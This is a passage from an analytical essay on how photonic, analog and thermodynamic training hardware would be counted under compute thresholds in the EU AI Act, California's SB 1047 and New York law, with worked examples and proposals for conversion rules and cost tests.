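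At θ ≈ 74°, sin(θ/2) is 0.6 and cos(θ/2) is 0.8, so inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 2.2 and −0.4. The interferometer has multiplied the inputs by a 2 × 2 matrix. All four entries depend on θ, so no component stores an individual weight.

A mesh of n(n − 1)/2 interferometers can multiply n inputs by any matrix that preserves the total power of the light. Two such meshes with a row of attenuators between them can multiply the inputs by any n × n matrix, up to an overall scale factor.

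Other chips use modulators, which vary the brightness of a beam. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a core with only two modulators and a receiver that accumulates charge. The core can change its weight 60 billion times a second, and its rating of 120 billion operations per second matches one multiply-accumulate (two operations) per change. It apparently computes its products one after another, so someone could count them directly.

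### A shared scale factor

An optical core can distinguish only a limited number of levels, while floating-point numbers range from tiny to enormous. Block floating point accommodates this range by giving each group of numbers one shared scale factor. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that Lightmatter developed. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 2 and the inputs are 300 and 100, all in BF16. The exact answer is 0.5×300 + 2×100 = 350.

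1. A digital circuit divides each group by its largest value. The weights become 0.25 and 1, and the inputs become 1 and 0.333.
2. It rounds these to multiples of 1/127, giving 32 and 127 for the weights and 127 and 42 for the inputs.
3. The analog core multiplies and adds. A converter reads the result in steps of 2/127 and outputs 37.
4. A digital circuit multiplies 37 × 2/127 by the two scale factors, 2 and 300. The result is 349.6, which BF16 rounds to 350.

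The digital circuits at the edges therefore do floating-point arithmetic, which counts under either reading. For a core with n inputs and n outputs, scaling the inputs takes n divisions. Each output then needs about three operations to combine the scale factors, apply them and add the result to a running total. The total is about 4n operations, or roughly 2/n of the 2n² operations in the matrix-vector product.

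The ratio is 25% at n = 8 and 1.6% at n = 128. Basumallik and colleagues found that all six test networks lost less than 1% of their FP32 quality with n = 8. With n = 128, four of the six stayed within that limit before fine-tuning, if the device amplified the analog signal before converting it. A developer who chose small cores for accuracy would therefore have more operations to count.

### Lightmatter's processor

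Lightmatter built a processor that uses this format. *Nature* published the results in April 2025 as *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*. The processor's package contains six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. Lightmatter rates it at 65.5 trillion 16-bit block floating-point operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. A provider could use that rate as the peak speed in the European Commission's hardware-based formula with little adjustment. At 50% utilisation, about 35,000 of these processors would take 100 days to reach 10^25 operations.

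Lightmatter's processor ran trained versions of ResNet (which classifies images), BERT (which processes text) and a network that plays Atari games. Its accuracy approached that of FP32 without fine-tuning. Lightmatter does not report training a model on the processor.

Programmers can use the processor through PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, much as they would use a GPU. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes another optical core connected to PyTorch. It has nine inputs and three outputs and also runs trained networks.

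### Measuring gradients with light

Training also requires weight gradients, which combine a layer's inputs with its errors. Pai, Sun and colleagues, in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*, a 2023 paper in *Science*, obtained them from interference inside a chip. They sent light carrying the input forward through a mesh and light carrying the error backward. A computer then combined the two signals into a third input and sent that forward. On each pass, a camera measured the power p at every phase shifter, and the gradient for that phase shifter was

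(p_combined − p_forward − p_backward)/2.

If the forward field at a phase shifter is 3, the backward field is 2, and they are in phase on the third pass, the powers on the three passes are 9, 4 and 25. The formula gives (25 − 9 − 4)/2 = 6, the product of the two fields.

This method would hardly reduce a literal count of the operations in the gradient step. The computer does two subtractions and a halving for each phase shifter and training example, while an ordinary weight gradient takes two operations per weight. Pai and colleagues also designed a circuit that would subtract the powers electronically and adjust the phase shifter without converting anything to digital numbers. They demonstrated the circuit's electronics on a single phase shifter.

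The chip had 15 interferometers and multiplied by a 4 × 4 matrix. Pai and colleagues reprogrammed it for each of three layers, while a computer handled the activation functions. They trained it on 200 points in a plane and tested it on 50. *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (Pai, Sun and colleagues, 2022 preprint) gives a test accuracy of 96% for classifying points as inside or outside a circle. (The later manuscript gives 93%, apparently because it swaps the test and training figures.) Test accuracy for separating points in two crescent shapes was 94%, or 98% with calculated phases instead of measured ones. Some runs took 31 hours, mostly spent moving the camera around the chip. The team only simulated a larger version with 64 inputs, which recognised about 95% of handwritten digits when the simulation included hardware errors.

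At eight real operations per complex multiply-accumulate, a thousand training steps on this chip would come to only about a million digital-equivalent operations.

### Training demonstrations since 2025

*Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim, 2025) describes a network at Nokia Bell Labs with two inputs, eight hidden units and one output, for a total of 24 weights. The chip itself computes the hidden layer's activation function and its slope, which Pai and colleagues had left to a computer, but a microcontroller still calculates the final error. The best accuracy was 92.5% on a task of separating points in a plane. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to the reference list of *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026).

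When Ashtiani and colleagues trained the same network digitally and copied the weights to the chip, its accuracy varied widely from one attempt to the next. The digital model did not account for small manufacturing differences between components, whereas training on the chip compensated for them. Developers therefore have a technical reason to train on the chip, regardless of which operations the law counts.

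*Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a larger chip, not yet made, with 1,796 adjustable parameters. In simulation, it recognised 94.49% of handwritten digits. After ordinary digital training, the team fine-tuned the simulated hardware by changing all the parameters at once and comparing the results, which takes a small, fixed number of passes per step. Changing the parameters one at a time would take 3,592 passes per step. Backpropagation needs the equivalent of about three forward passes, so the one-at-a-time method would use roughly 1,200 times as many operations per step as backpropagation, on optical or digital hardware.

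### Mirage and arithmetic with remainders

*Mirage* (Demirkiran, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a photonic processor for training that uses integers inside the optical core. The processor starts with FP32 numbers and gives each group of 16 a shared exponent, which leaves a sign and four bits for each number. Multiplying 16 pairs of these numbers and adding the products can give totals as large as 3,600. Reading such totals exactly would normally take a high-resolution converter, which uses a lot of energy.

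Mirage avoids this by replacing each integer with its remainders after division by 31, 32 and 33. For example, 1,000 becomes 8, 8 and 10, and no other number from 0 to 32,735 has the same three remainders. The core can add and multiply the remainders for each divisor separately, and digital circuits reconstruct the answer afterwards. The converters never need to distinguish more than 33 levels.

Light can produce remainders because its phase repeats after every full turn. Suppose one unit of phase is 1/31 of a turn. To multiply 5 by 3, the processor applies a voltage representing 3 to phase shifters of lengths 1, 2 and 4. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so switches send the light through the shifters of lengths 1 and 4 and around the shifter of length 2. The phase moves by 3 + 12 = 15 units. If the next stage multiplies 7 by 4, it adds 28 units. The total of 43 is one full turn plus 12 units,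 so the detector reads 12, the remainder of 43 after division by 31.

Demirkiran and colleagues modelled Mirage in software and did not build a chip. The image classifier ResNet50 reached 75.15% accuracy with Mirage's number format and 75.17% with FP32. The accuracy tests left out optical noise, although the team allowed for it when calculating laser power.

Mirage would do all three matrix products of a training step with light. It can load a new set of numbers in about five nanoseconds, so in principle it could also multiply the changing matrices in attention. It could therefore handle more than 89% of a training run, the limit calculated earlier for hardware that multiplies only by stored weights.

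Some digital work would remain. Each result from the core replaces 32 digital operations but needs at least one FP32 addition to combine it with the other partial results. If such hardware computed all the products in the frontier run of 1.3×10^27 operations, those additions would total about 4×10^25, so even a literal count would exceed the EU threshold. The count would stay below 10^26 if it included only these additions, but California and New York also count integer operations, and reconstructing each result from its remainders takes several. Three digital operations per result would bring the total to 1.2×10^26.

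### The interface or the physics inside

In the example with the answer 350, a court could look at the interface and find that the whole operation "involves" floating-point numbers under Article 3(67) of the AI Act. Or it could look at the physics inside, where beams of light combine and a converter reads 37, and count only the scaling at the input and output.

Ordinary digital chips give us a reason to classify operations by the numbers a chip takes in and returns, rather than by its internal steps. To multiply 6.25 by 3, a floating-point circuit can multiply the integers 25 and 3 and handle the exponent separately, giving 75 × 2^−2 = 18.75. Engineers call this a floating-point operation even though its main step multiplies integers. A photonic chip that uses block floating point divides the work in a similar way, except that many numbers share a scale and light does the multiplying. It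 would be inconsistent to classify the photonic chip's operations by their inner step when we don't do so for digital chips.

Mirage's number format fits the EU definition slightly better than Lightmatter's. Mirage's numbers remain integers with a shared exponent, which is close to how the Act describes floating-point numbers. Lightmatter's scale factor can be any BF16 value, such as 300, so the scaled numbers inside the core do not have an exponent in the usual sense. But both designs take in and return ordinary floating-point numbers, so the difference matters only if a court considers the format used inside the chip.

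GPUs can multiply small matrices with a single instruction, and developers count every multiply-accumulate in it. That is a reason to count a photonic chip's matrix products the same way, though a provider could still argue, as with analog memory arrays, that a whole matrix product is one operation.

The use of remainders raises the same question about the term "integer operations". Mirage is designed so that every input, weight and output in its optical core stands for an integer, and its lasers are meant to be strong enough to keep the levels distinct. Digital electronics also represents exact values with imperfect voltages. The main difference is that a digital circuit restores a clean value after each step, while Mirage lets the phase build up over 16 multiplications before rounding it. That difference seems too small to put Mirage outside the ordinary meaning of "integer operation",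 so the literal reading is weak in California and New York too. A regulator would still have to count each original product once, because counting the work on all three sets of remainders would triple the total.

The trouble with relying on the interface is that the maker chooses it. Suppose the same optical core does all the products in a run of 1.2×10^26 digital-equivalent operations. Leaving aside the digital work at the edges, the count would be:

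| What enters and leaves the core | EU count | California and New York count |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point numbers | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Integers | 0 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Light or voltages from another analog part | 0 | 0 |

Switching to integers need not reduce accuracy much. In the comparison that Demirkiran and colleagues cite, ResNet50 reached 75.03% when trained digitally with 12-bit integers. The maker may not even have to change the arithmetic. In the earlier example, Lightmatter's circuits could apply the scale factors and return 350, or the card could return 37 and leave the scaling to the computer it plugs into. The optical operations would be the same either way, but only the card that returns 350 would have a floating-point interface.

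The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends treating floating-point and integer operations equally at any precision. That would close the gap between the first two rows of the table but not the third, which could become more important as chips improve. *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes a choice between optical engines for matrix products and networks that are optical from end to end. Nanowerk's *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026) reports that a system from Xidian University in China already does the nonlinear steps of reinforcement learning with light, without converting signals back to electronics for those steps. Systems with fewer conversions have fewer interfaces where a floating-point number or an integer appears.

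A court that has to apply the existing definitions should still count operations by the interface rather than the physics, and should look for that interface in the training program rather than at the edge of the card. If the program specifies the product of two floating-point matrices, it doesn't matter which component applies the scale factors. A developer could still change the count by rewriting the program to use integers, or by training a network that passes light directly between layers. Only the measure reading would give the same count in every row.

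## Physical systems that learn by settling

A photonic chip that multiplies matrices with light computes a product that a program specifies, so it can be compared with a digital calculation. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) contrasts hardware that copies a digital network operation by operation with hardware that does whatever its physics does most naturally. A circuit that learns by settling into a stable state may have no list of multiplications, so even the measure reading needs a new rule to produce a number. The number could be zero, the operations needed to simulate the physics digitally, or the operations needed to train an equally good digital model. All three options have serious flaws. The problem is not urgent, because experiments so far are trillions of times smaller than a run of 10^25 operations.

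### Settle, nudge, settle again

A hypothetical circuit has two adjustable resistors. One joins an input wire at 6 volts to an output wire and has a conductance of 1 millisiemens. The other joins the output wire to ground, at 0 volts, and has a conductance of 2 millisiemens. The output voltage moves until as much current flows into the output wire as out of it, which happens at 2 volts, where both currents are 4 milliamps. The resistors also give off the least heat at this voltage, 24 milliwatts, compared with 27 milliwatts at 1 volt or 3 volts.

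Suppose the target is 3 volts. A training step then goes as follows:

1. The circuit settles freely at 2 volts. The voltage drops by 4 across the first resistor and by 2 across the second.
2. An extra current of 0.3 milliamps pushes the output toward the target. The circuit settles again, at 2.1 volts, and the drops become 3.9 and 2.1.
3. Each conductance changes according to how much the square of its own voltage drop fell. For the first resistor this is 16 − 15.21 = 0.79, so its conductance rises. For the second it is 4 − 4.41 = −0.41, so its conductance falls.

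With a learning rate of 0.1, the conductances become 1.079 and 1.959, and the free output rises from 2 volts to 2.13. Further steps bring it closer to 3 volts.

Abbott and Machta (2026), in *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning*, give the formula behind this rule:

dL/dg ≈ [(Δv_nudged)² − (Δv_free)²] / 2β

Here L is the loss, g a conductance, Δv the voltage drop across it and β the strength of the nudge. If the loss is half the squared error, β is 0.3 in the example, and the formula gives gradients of −1.32 and 0.68. Calculus gives −1.33 and 0.67, and a smaller nudge would bring the formula's results closer to these values. This method estimates the gradient for each resistor from that resistor's own voltages, without a separate backward calculation.

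*Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2016) introduced the general method, which applies to any system that settles where some energy E is lowest. With the nudge, the system minimises E + βC, where C measures the error at the output and β is the strength of the nudge. Scellier and Bengio proved that, as β approaches zero, comparing the two settled states gives the same update as ordinary gradient descent. In software, they trained networks with up to three hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits with 2–3% error. They considered the method less practical on digital chips, which need a long numerical search to find each settled state, and expected analog circuits to find it efficiently.

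The free settling serves as a forward pass, the nudged settling passes errors back, and the local comparison gives the weight gradients. But during each settling, all the voltages adjust to one another at once, with no marked boundary between one operation and the next.

### Two physical experiments

*Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit with 32 adjustable elements. Each element is a pair of transistors, one in each of two copies of the network. One copy settles freely while the other also receives the target output, so the circuit can compare both states without storing either. A shared capacitor controls the conductance of both transistors in a pair. A small circuit charges or drains the capacitor according to the difference between the two transistors' squared voltage drops. A computer supplies the examples and switches learning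 on and off, but does not calculate the updates.

The circuit learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network of plain resistors cannot perform this function. Dillavou and colleagues trained the circuit for ten seconds, or about 100,000 steps of 100 microseconds each, and it reached its final state after about five seconds. It also learned in four seconds to fit a curve to eight points. The voltages settle in about a microsecond. Small faults in the update circuits limited the accuracy, and the capacitors do not hold their values well over time.

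In *Training an Ising Machine with Equilibrium Propagation* (2023), Laydevant, Marković and Grollier used a commercial D-Wave machine. An Ising machine has many spins, which can only point up or down, and adjustable couplings that make pairs of spins tend to agree or disagree. It looks for the lowest-energy arrangement by annealing, which means letting the spins flip easily at first and gradually freezing them. To nudge the machine, the researchers biased the output spins toward the correct answer, loosened all the spins slightly and froze them again.

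The network had 784 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 40 outputs, four for each digit. After training on 1,000 images, it recognised 88.8% of 100 test images, at least as good as software versions of the same design. But most of the training was digital. An ordinary computer multiplied each image by the first layer's 94,080 weights and used the spins' final states to calculate the updates to all the weights. In a conventional network of this size, the computer's part would take about 386,000 operations per image and the spins' part about 19,000, less than 5% of the total. The literal and measure readings would therefore give nearly the same count for this experiment.

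### Larger circuits exist only in simulation

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* that physical transistor networks of Dillavou's type have not exceeded 32 elements, but they simulated much larger ones. A simulated circuit with 1,247 transistors recognised 98% of small images of digits. Another, with 13,664 transistors, learned to write short sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens, and 94.8% of its sentences were grammatical at the sampling temperature used in training. An existing digital language model had already converted each token into the list of numbers that this circuit took as input.

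It is unclear whether such circuits could learn what large language models learn. In a circuit, attention typically requires multiplying one voltage by another. Nudging a multiplier's output does not affect the circuit before it, so the elements there receive no learning signal. Abbott and Machta add components that carry the signal backward. Their simulated circuit has 444 adjustable parameters and 3,217 components, and it learned to find an item earlier in a short sequence and copy what came with it. They conjecture that a system cannot learn such tasks efficiently if it simply minimises an energy and its elements influence each other equally in both directions.

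### Chips that settle into noise

A noisy system settles into a pattern of fluctuation instead of one fixed state, and thermodynamic chips use this behavior to compute. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a chip that takes the parameters of a probability distribution and returns random samples from it. Extropic (2026) has shipped a desktop platform built around its X0 chip to early users. It also claims energy savings of several orders of magnitude, but for "a Z1-like chip", which suggests that the figure comes from a model of the hardware rather than a measurement.

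Extropic's *Z1T* describes transformer-like models that would split their work between the Z1 chip and digital chips. The Z1 would average many samples to produce ordinary vectors. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many samples, so a count of samples would depend on the accuracy the designer wanted.

Designers also partly control how work is split between countable and uncountable operations. Diffusion models alternate between running a neural network and drawing random samples. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) notes that the method does not fix how much work each part does. A developer could therefore move work from the network, whose operations are easy to count, to the sampler.

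A developer could therefore move work from the network, whose operations are easy to count, to the sampler.

Normal Computing, another start-up, has a thermodynamic chip called CN101. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) presents it as a way to meet AI's growing demand for computing power. TechRadar's *Chip designer you've never heard of brings out first thermodynamic silicon* lists its intended uses as large-scale linear algebra and random sampling. Neither company appears to have reported training a large model on its chips.

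Other results also need careful interpretation. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes a simulated machine with 63,143 parameters, and its energy advantage of more than ten million times is an estimate for running the trained machine. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports measurements on real hardware, but it uses reprogrammable digital chips, whose arithmetic could count as integer operations. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) describes a physical analog chip that solves a puzzle about dividing networks. The chip does not learn, and the fastest result came from a simulation of a larger circuit.

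### Counting nothing

On the literal reading, a settling counts as zero operations, and the total includes only the digital work around it. A whole settling could count as one "mathematical operation" under the EU definition, but Dillavou and colleagues' XOR run would then total only about 200,000 operations, two per step.

Counting a settling as zero operations is easy to apply, and the argument from fair warning is stronger here than for any other hardware because there is no accepted convention for counting a settling. The developer of an analog memory array can at least use the convention of two operations per weight.

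The drawback is that the same training can count in full or not at all. Pandey and colleagues simulated their language circuit on a workstation, so the arithmetic counts on either reading. If someone built the circuit and trained it the same way, the literal count would drop to the digital work at its edges, although the resulting model could be just as good. Momeni and colleagues note that simulating physical hardware usually takes more computation than training a conventional network, so the simulated version could count for more than an ordinary digital model.

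### Counting the cost of a simulation

A computer can find the settled output of the two-resistor circuit with one addition, one division and one multiplication: 6 × 1/(1 + 2) = 2. The standard method for solving the equations of a resistor network with n free wires takes about ⅔n³ operations, or 670 million for a thousand wires. If the network contains transistors, the computer has to solve the equations repeatedly, because a transistor's conductance depends on the voltages.

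These methods calculate only the final state. A simulation could also follow the voltages as they settle, and with the simplest step-by-step method, each further decimal place of accuracy takes about ten times as many steps. A more detailed simulation could model the electric fields in and around the wires on a three-dimensional grid. Halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many points and typically requires twice as many time steps, so the number of operations rises sixteenfold. Ten halvings raise it about a trillionfold. Momeni and colleagues warn that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the device and its number of inputs and outputs. A simulation can always include more detail, so the operation count has no upper limit until a rule fixes what to simulate and how accurately.

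The operation count also depends on the method a computer would use for the same task, as it does for optical Fourier transforms. The D-Wave network's 160 hidden and output neurons have 2^160 possible arrangements, or about 1.5×10^48. Checking them all for a single image would far exceed every legal threshold. If the hidden neurons connect only to the outputs, a computer can instead try the 2^40 output arrangements and work out the best hidden neurons for each, in about 10^16 operations. Simulated annealing, which imitates the machine's search in software, would take about 2×10^7 operations, assuming 1,000 rounds of updates. It does not guarantee the best arrangement, but in Laydevant and colleagues' tests it trained the network nearly as well as the hardware did.

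A regulator could ask for the simulation that uses the fewest operations and still trains the system successfully. That would rule out the absurd totals, since training tolerates some error. Pandey and colleagues' digit circuit, with inputs of up to 1 volt, stayed near 90% accuracy when they added random errors of about 30 millivolts to every voltage reading. But finding that simulation means repeating the training in software at several levels of accuracy, which for a large system could cost more than the developer saved by building the hardware.

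### Counting the cost of an equally good digital model

The remaining option is to estimate how many operations a digital network would need to match the trained system's performance, regardless of the physics involved. This has some appeal because regulators care about compute mainly as a sign of capability.

But the count would not measure how much computation took place. Suppose two companies run identical circuits for the same time, one on good text and the other on scrambled text. The circuits do the same physical work, but the first might match a large digital model while the second matches an untrained one. As with the optical Fourier transform, the count would also fall whenever digital methods improved.

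Small differences in performance would produce large differences in the count. Under Filipovich and colleagues' fits for backpropagation, a model with 1.5% lower loss would count for about 24% more operations. The count would also depend on the choice of test, since a circuit might match one digital model at grammar and a much smaller one at arithmetic.

The result would also come too late to serve as an estimate before training. In the EU, the calculation would be unnecessary, since Article 51(1)(a) already covers models with high-impact capabilities whatever their compute. In California and New York, it would add a capability test to laws whose thresholds refer only to operations.

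### How far these experiments are from 10^25

The operations can be estimated roughly with the architecture-based method, by counting six per adjustable element for each training example. This may understate the work, because each settling can involve more than one pass through the network. The D-Wave figure below uses the 405,000 operations per image calculated above.

| Experiment | Evidence | Adjustable elements | Examples | Rough count | 10^25 is larger by |
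|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (Dillavou and colleagues) | Measured | 32 | 100,000 | 1.9×10^7 | 5×10^17 |
| Digits (Laydevant and colleagues), one pass through the data | Measured, mostly digital | 98,880 | 1,000 | 4×10^8 | 2.5×10^16 |
| Short sentences (Pandey and colleagues) | Simulated | 13,664 | 631,000 | 5.2×10^10 | 1.9×10^14 |

Momeni and colleagues found that no method for training physical networks had yet matched backpropagation in scale and performance. Dillavou and colleagues are hopeful about scaling up their circuits, because all the elements update at once, so a training step takes no longer in a larger circuit. They think roughly ten million elements could fit on a 10-square-millimetre chip. At the prototype's 100 microseconds per step, and ignoring the time needed to switch between examples, about 1.9 million such chips would reach 10^25 rough equivalents in 100 days. With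 one-microsecond steps, 19,000 chips would be enough, assuming circuits of that size could learn something useful.

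## Proposals for counting or replacing operations

In 2024, California legislators considered a rule much like the last option for settling circuits, which compares a trained system with an equally good digital model. They soon replaced it with a cost test. A law could also set its threshold in energy or time, or include a rule for converting physical work into operations.

The hypothetical hybrid run from the discussion of the EU guidelines can be used to test each proposal. In that run, 2,000 GPUs and 400 optical units operate for 100 days, and each group does 8.64×10^24 operations, for a total of 1.73×10^25. The California proposals use a threshold of 10^26, so testing them requires a run ten times larger, with 20,000 GPUs and 4,000 optical units. The GPUs alone then do 8.64×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but the total of 1.73×10^26 is above it.

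### Covering models by expected performance

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in February 2024. The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to or better than a model trained with that many operations in 2024, as assessed by common benchmarks.

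The performance clause suits analog and optical training well because it uses integer or floating-point operations only to describe the comparison model. The developer's own model needs "a quantity of computing power sufficiently large" to perform as well as the comparison model. The bill gives no unit for that quantity, so a court would not have to decide what kind of operation an optical system performs.

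Predicting performance is harder. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of the threshold. The comparison model therefore did not exist yet, and developers would have had to extrapolate from smaller ones. Hooker points out that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for pre-training loss, and that results are often inconsistent for practical tasks, which are what benchmarks measure.

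If the optical units are as accurate as GPUs, the larger hybrid run should perform like a digital run of 1.73×10^26 operations, and the clause covers it. But Wu and colleagues' simulated analog models needed about 80% more compute to match digital ones. If the same were true of the hybrid run, it would perform like a digital run of 9.6×10^25 operations, just below the threshold. An improvement of about 4% in training methods since 2024 would bring it back within the clause, and no developer could forecast performance that precisely.

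The words "in 2024" fix the standard of comparison while training methods keep improving. Once training methods became about six times as efficient as in 2024, the clause would cover even the original hybrid run of 1.73×10^25 operations, along with an all-digital run of the same size. An earlier draft also attached "in 2024" to the operation count. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes that as leftover language, which Wiener had agreed to remove.

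Critics feared that the bill would cover smaller models over time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and this led Wiener to drop the clause in June. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes the senator as saying at a town hall shortly before, "We're not looking to cover startups."

To avoid covering too many models, the April draft let developers claim an exemption for a model that was no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. But the developer had to certify the basis for this claim under penalty of perjury, a demanding requirement for a small company that is unsure how its model will perform.

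A legislature could keep most of the benefit by applying the performance clause only to models trained partly on hardware that the operation count leaves out. The clause would then not cover efficient digital models. But the developer of a hybrid model would still face the uncertainty and would have a reason to predict poor performance.

### A cost test

The June amendments required a model to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August, the developer calculates this cost from the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training.

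Since a model had to meet both conditions, the cost test could only narrow the bill's coverage. On the literal reading, the larger hybrid run has 8.64×10^25 operations, so it falls outside the bill however much it costs.

If the optical operations do count, someone has to price them, but a developer that builds its own optical units and doesn't rent them out has no cloud price to use. The table shows three ways to set a price. Its figures are based on a rough 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. They also assume that each optical unit costs $50,000 to build and lasts four years.

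| How to price the optical work | Optical units | GPUs | Total | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market price, so no cost | $0 | $60 million | $60 million | No |
| 100 days' share of the building cost | $14 million | $60 million | $74 million | No |
| Cloud price of the same work on GPUs | $60 million | $60 million | $121 million | Yes |

The last row best fits the wording of SB 1047, which bases the cost of a "quantity of computing power" on cloud rates rather than on what the developer paid for its machines. But this method requires converting the optical work into digital operations first, so the cost test still depends on how those operations are counted.

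Falling prices would also have weakened the test. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected that the compute needed to reach $100 million would rise every year. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run needs 1.43×10^26 operations to reach $100 million. If prices halve, it needs 2.9×10^26. The larger hybrid run would then cost about $60 million and fall outside the law even if all its optical operations were counted. Some readers replied that the change was mild, because dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the most expensive models.

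The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which opposed the bill, also criticized the $100 million test. It told Wiener that the test was "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely spend more than that on training. As evidence, it cited the many start-ups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. This is weak support because the bill counted only the computing cost of a single model, and companies spend investors' money on many other things.

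### Cost as a separate trigger

Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with a model covered by the law if it crosses either one. A cost threshold could cover models that the operation count misses. Suppose the developer of the larger hybrid run spends $60 million on GPU time and $45 million on human-written data. The total of $105 million would exceed a $100 million threshold, so the model would be covered even if no one priced the optical work or counted its operations.

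This result depends on the data purchase, because with free data the developer would again have to value the optical units. Casper and colleagues exclude hardware purchases from their definition of development, so the cost of building the units would apparently not count. They allow estimates based on the market value of compute, which they compare to "fair value" estimates in financial accounting. For hardware with no market, the obvious basis is the price of equivalent digital work, which again requires converting the optical work into digital operations.

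Casper and colleagues want the two thresholds to safeguard each other. A developer that buys a service from another company may know the price but not how much compute the service used. Conversely, they say, two devices may use different amounts of power for the same computation, "but the compute is unambiguous." That assumption fails for analog and optical hardware, where compute can be as hard to determine as cost.

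The proposal for itemised reports would help under any counting rule. Developers would have to describe each activity, show how they calculated its cost and compute, and justify any estimates or exclusions. A regulator would at least learn that 4,000 optical units were used in training, even if the developer counted their compute as zero.

### Energy and time

Energy and time are easy to measure without defining an operation, but they work badly as automatic triggers for mixed hardware. The EU already lists them among the indicators for designating individual models.

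Suppose each GPU draws 700 watts and each optical unit 300. A digital run of 10^25 operations at 50% utilisation would use about 3,900 megawatt-hours, so a legislature might set that as the energy equivalent of the EU's threshold. The original hybrid run would use about 3,650 megawatt-hours and fall below the threshold, although it does 73% more computation. A developer with older GPUs that used twice as much energy per operation would cross it at 5×10^24 operations. The rule would therefore favour efficient hardware regardless of how capable the resulting model was.

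A threshold in days would be useless, because a single GPU can also run for 100 days. A threshold in device-hours, the number of devices multiplied by their hours of use, would be a little better. A digital run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours. If the threshold were set at that level, the hybrid run would be covered, because it takes 5.8 million device-hours. But if the maker put twice as many optical components into each unit, 200 units would do the work of 400. The total would fall to 5.3 million device-hours, and the same model would no longer be covered.

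Energy records would also be a poor way to detect the optical units. The units do half of the hybrid run's work but use only 8% of its electricity, which a regulator could easily mistake for electricity used for cooling or networking.

### An express conversion rule

Converting physical work into operations is a recurring problem, so a law could state how to do it. One possible wording, invented here as an illustration, is "Count two operations for each multiply-accumulate in the matrix products that the training method specifies, whatever device performs them."

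For the original hybrid run, this rule gives 5.76×10^24 operations each for the forward pass, passing errors back, and the weight gradients. The total is 1.73×10^25, no matter which hardware computes each product. The developer can calculate it before training from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The rule would also count a model trained only with integers, which has zero operations under a literal reading of the EU definition, so it would be useful even if nobody ever trained a large model with light.

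Existing practice already provides most of a method for counting analog and optical operations. The Commerce Department's 2025 export rule required exporters to count operations regardless of hardware, and Erben and colleagues proposed counting only matrix multiplications. Heim and Koessler recommend following the Frontier Model Forum's guidance and, specifically, a method from a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues that counts operations from the model's architecture. The Forum's brief treats integer and floating-point operations equally, which would settle how to count integer operations. Counting from the architecture would also work for optical devices, because it gives the same result for an optical device as for a digital one.

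The words "that the training method specifies" are meant to prevent double counting. Suppose the optical units performed every product twice and averaged the results to reduce noise. The hardware would then carry out the equivalent of 2.59×10^25 operations, including the GPUs' share, but the illustrative rule would count only the 1.73×10^25 that the model needs.

Casper and colleagues might prefer the higher figure. They want developers to count all the compute they use, including theoretically unnecessary multiplications by zero that the hardware performs. This closes loopholes on digital chips, but on analog hardware the count would depend on how many readings an engineer takes, so a developer with noisier devices would report more compute for an equally good model.

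The rule would also need to specify whether to count Fourier transforms by the direct method or the fast algorithm. It would give zero or no answer for a settling circuit, which may have no matrix products. Even if it counted optical operations correctly, it would not specify which stages of development to include. Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum for leaving out the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs train another model. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of the stronger model it partly learned from.

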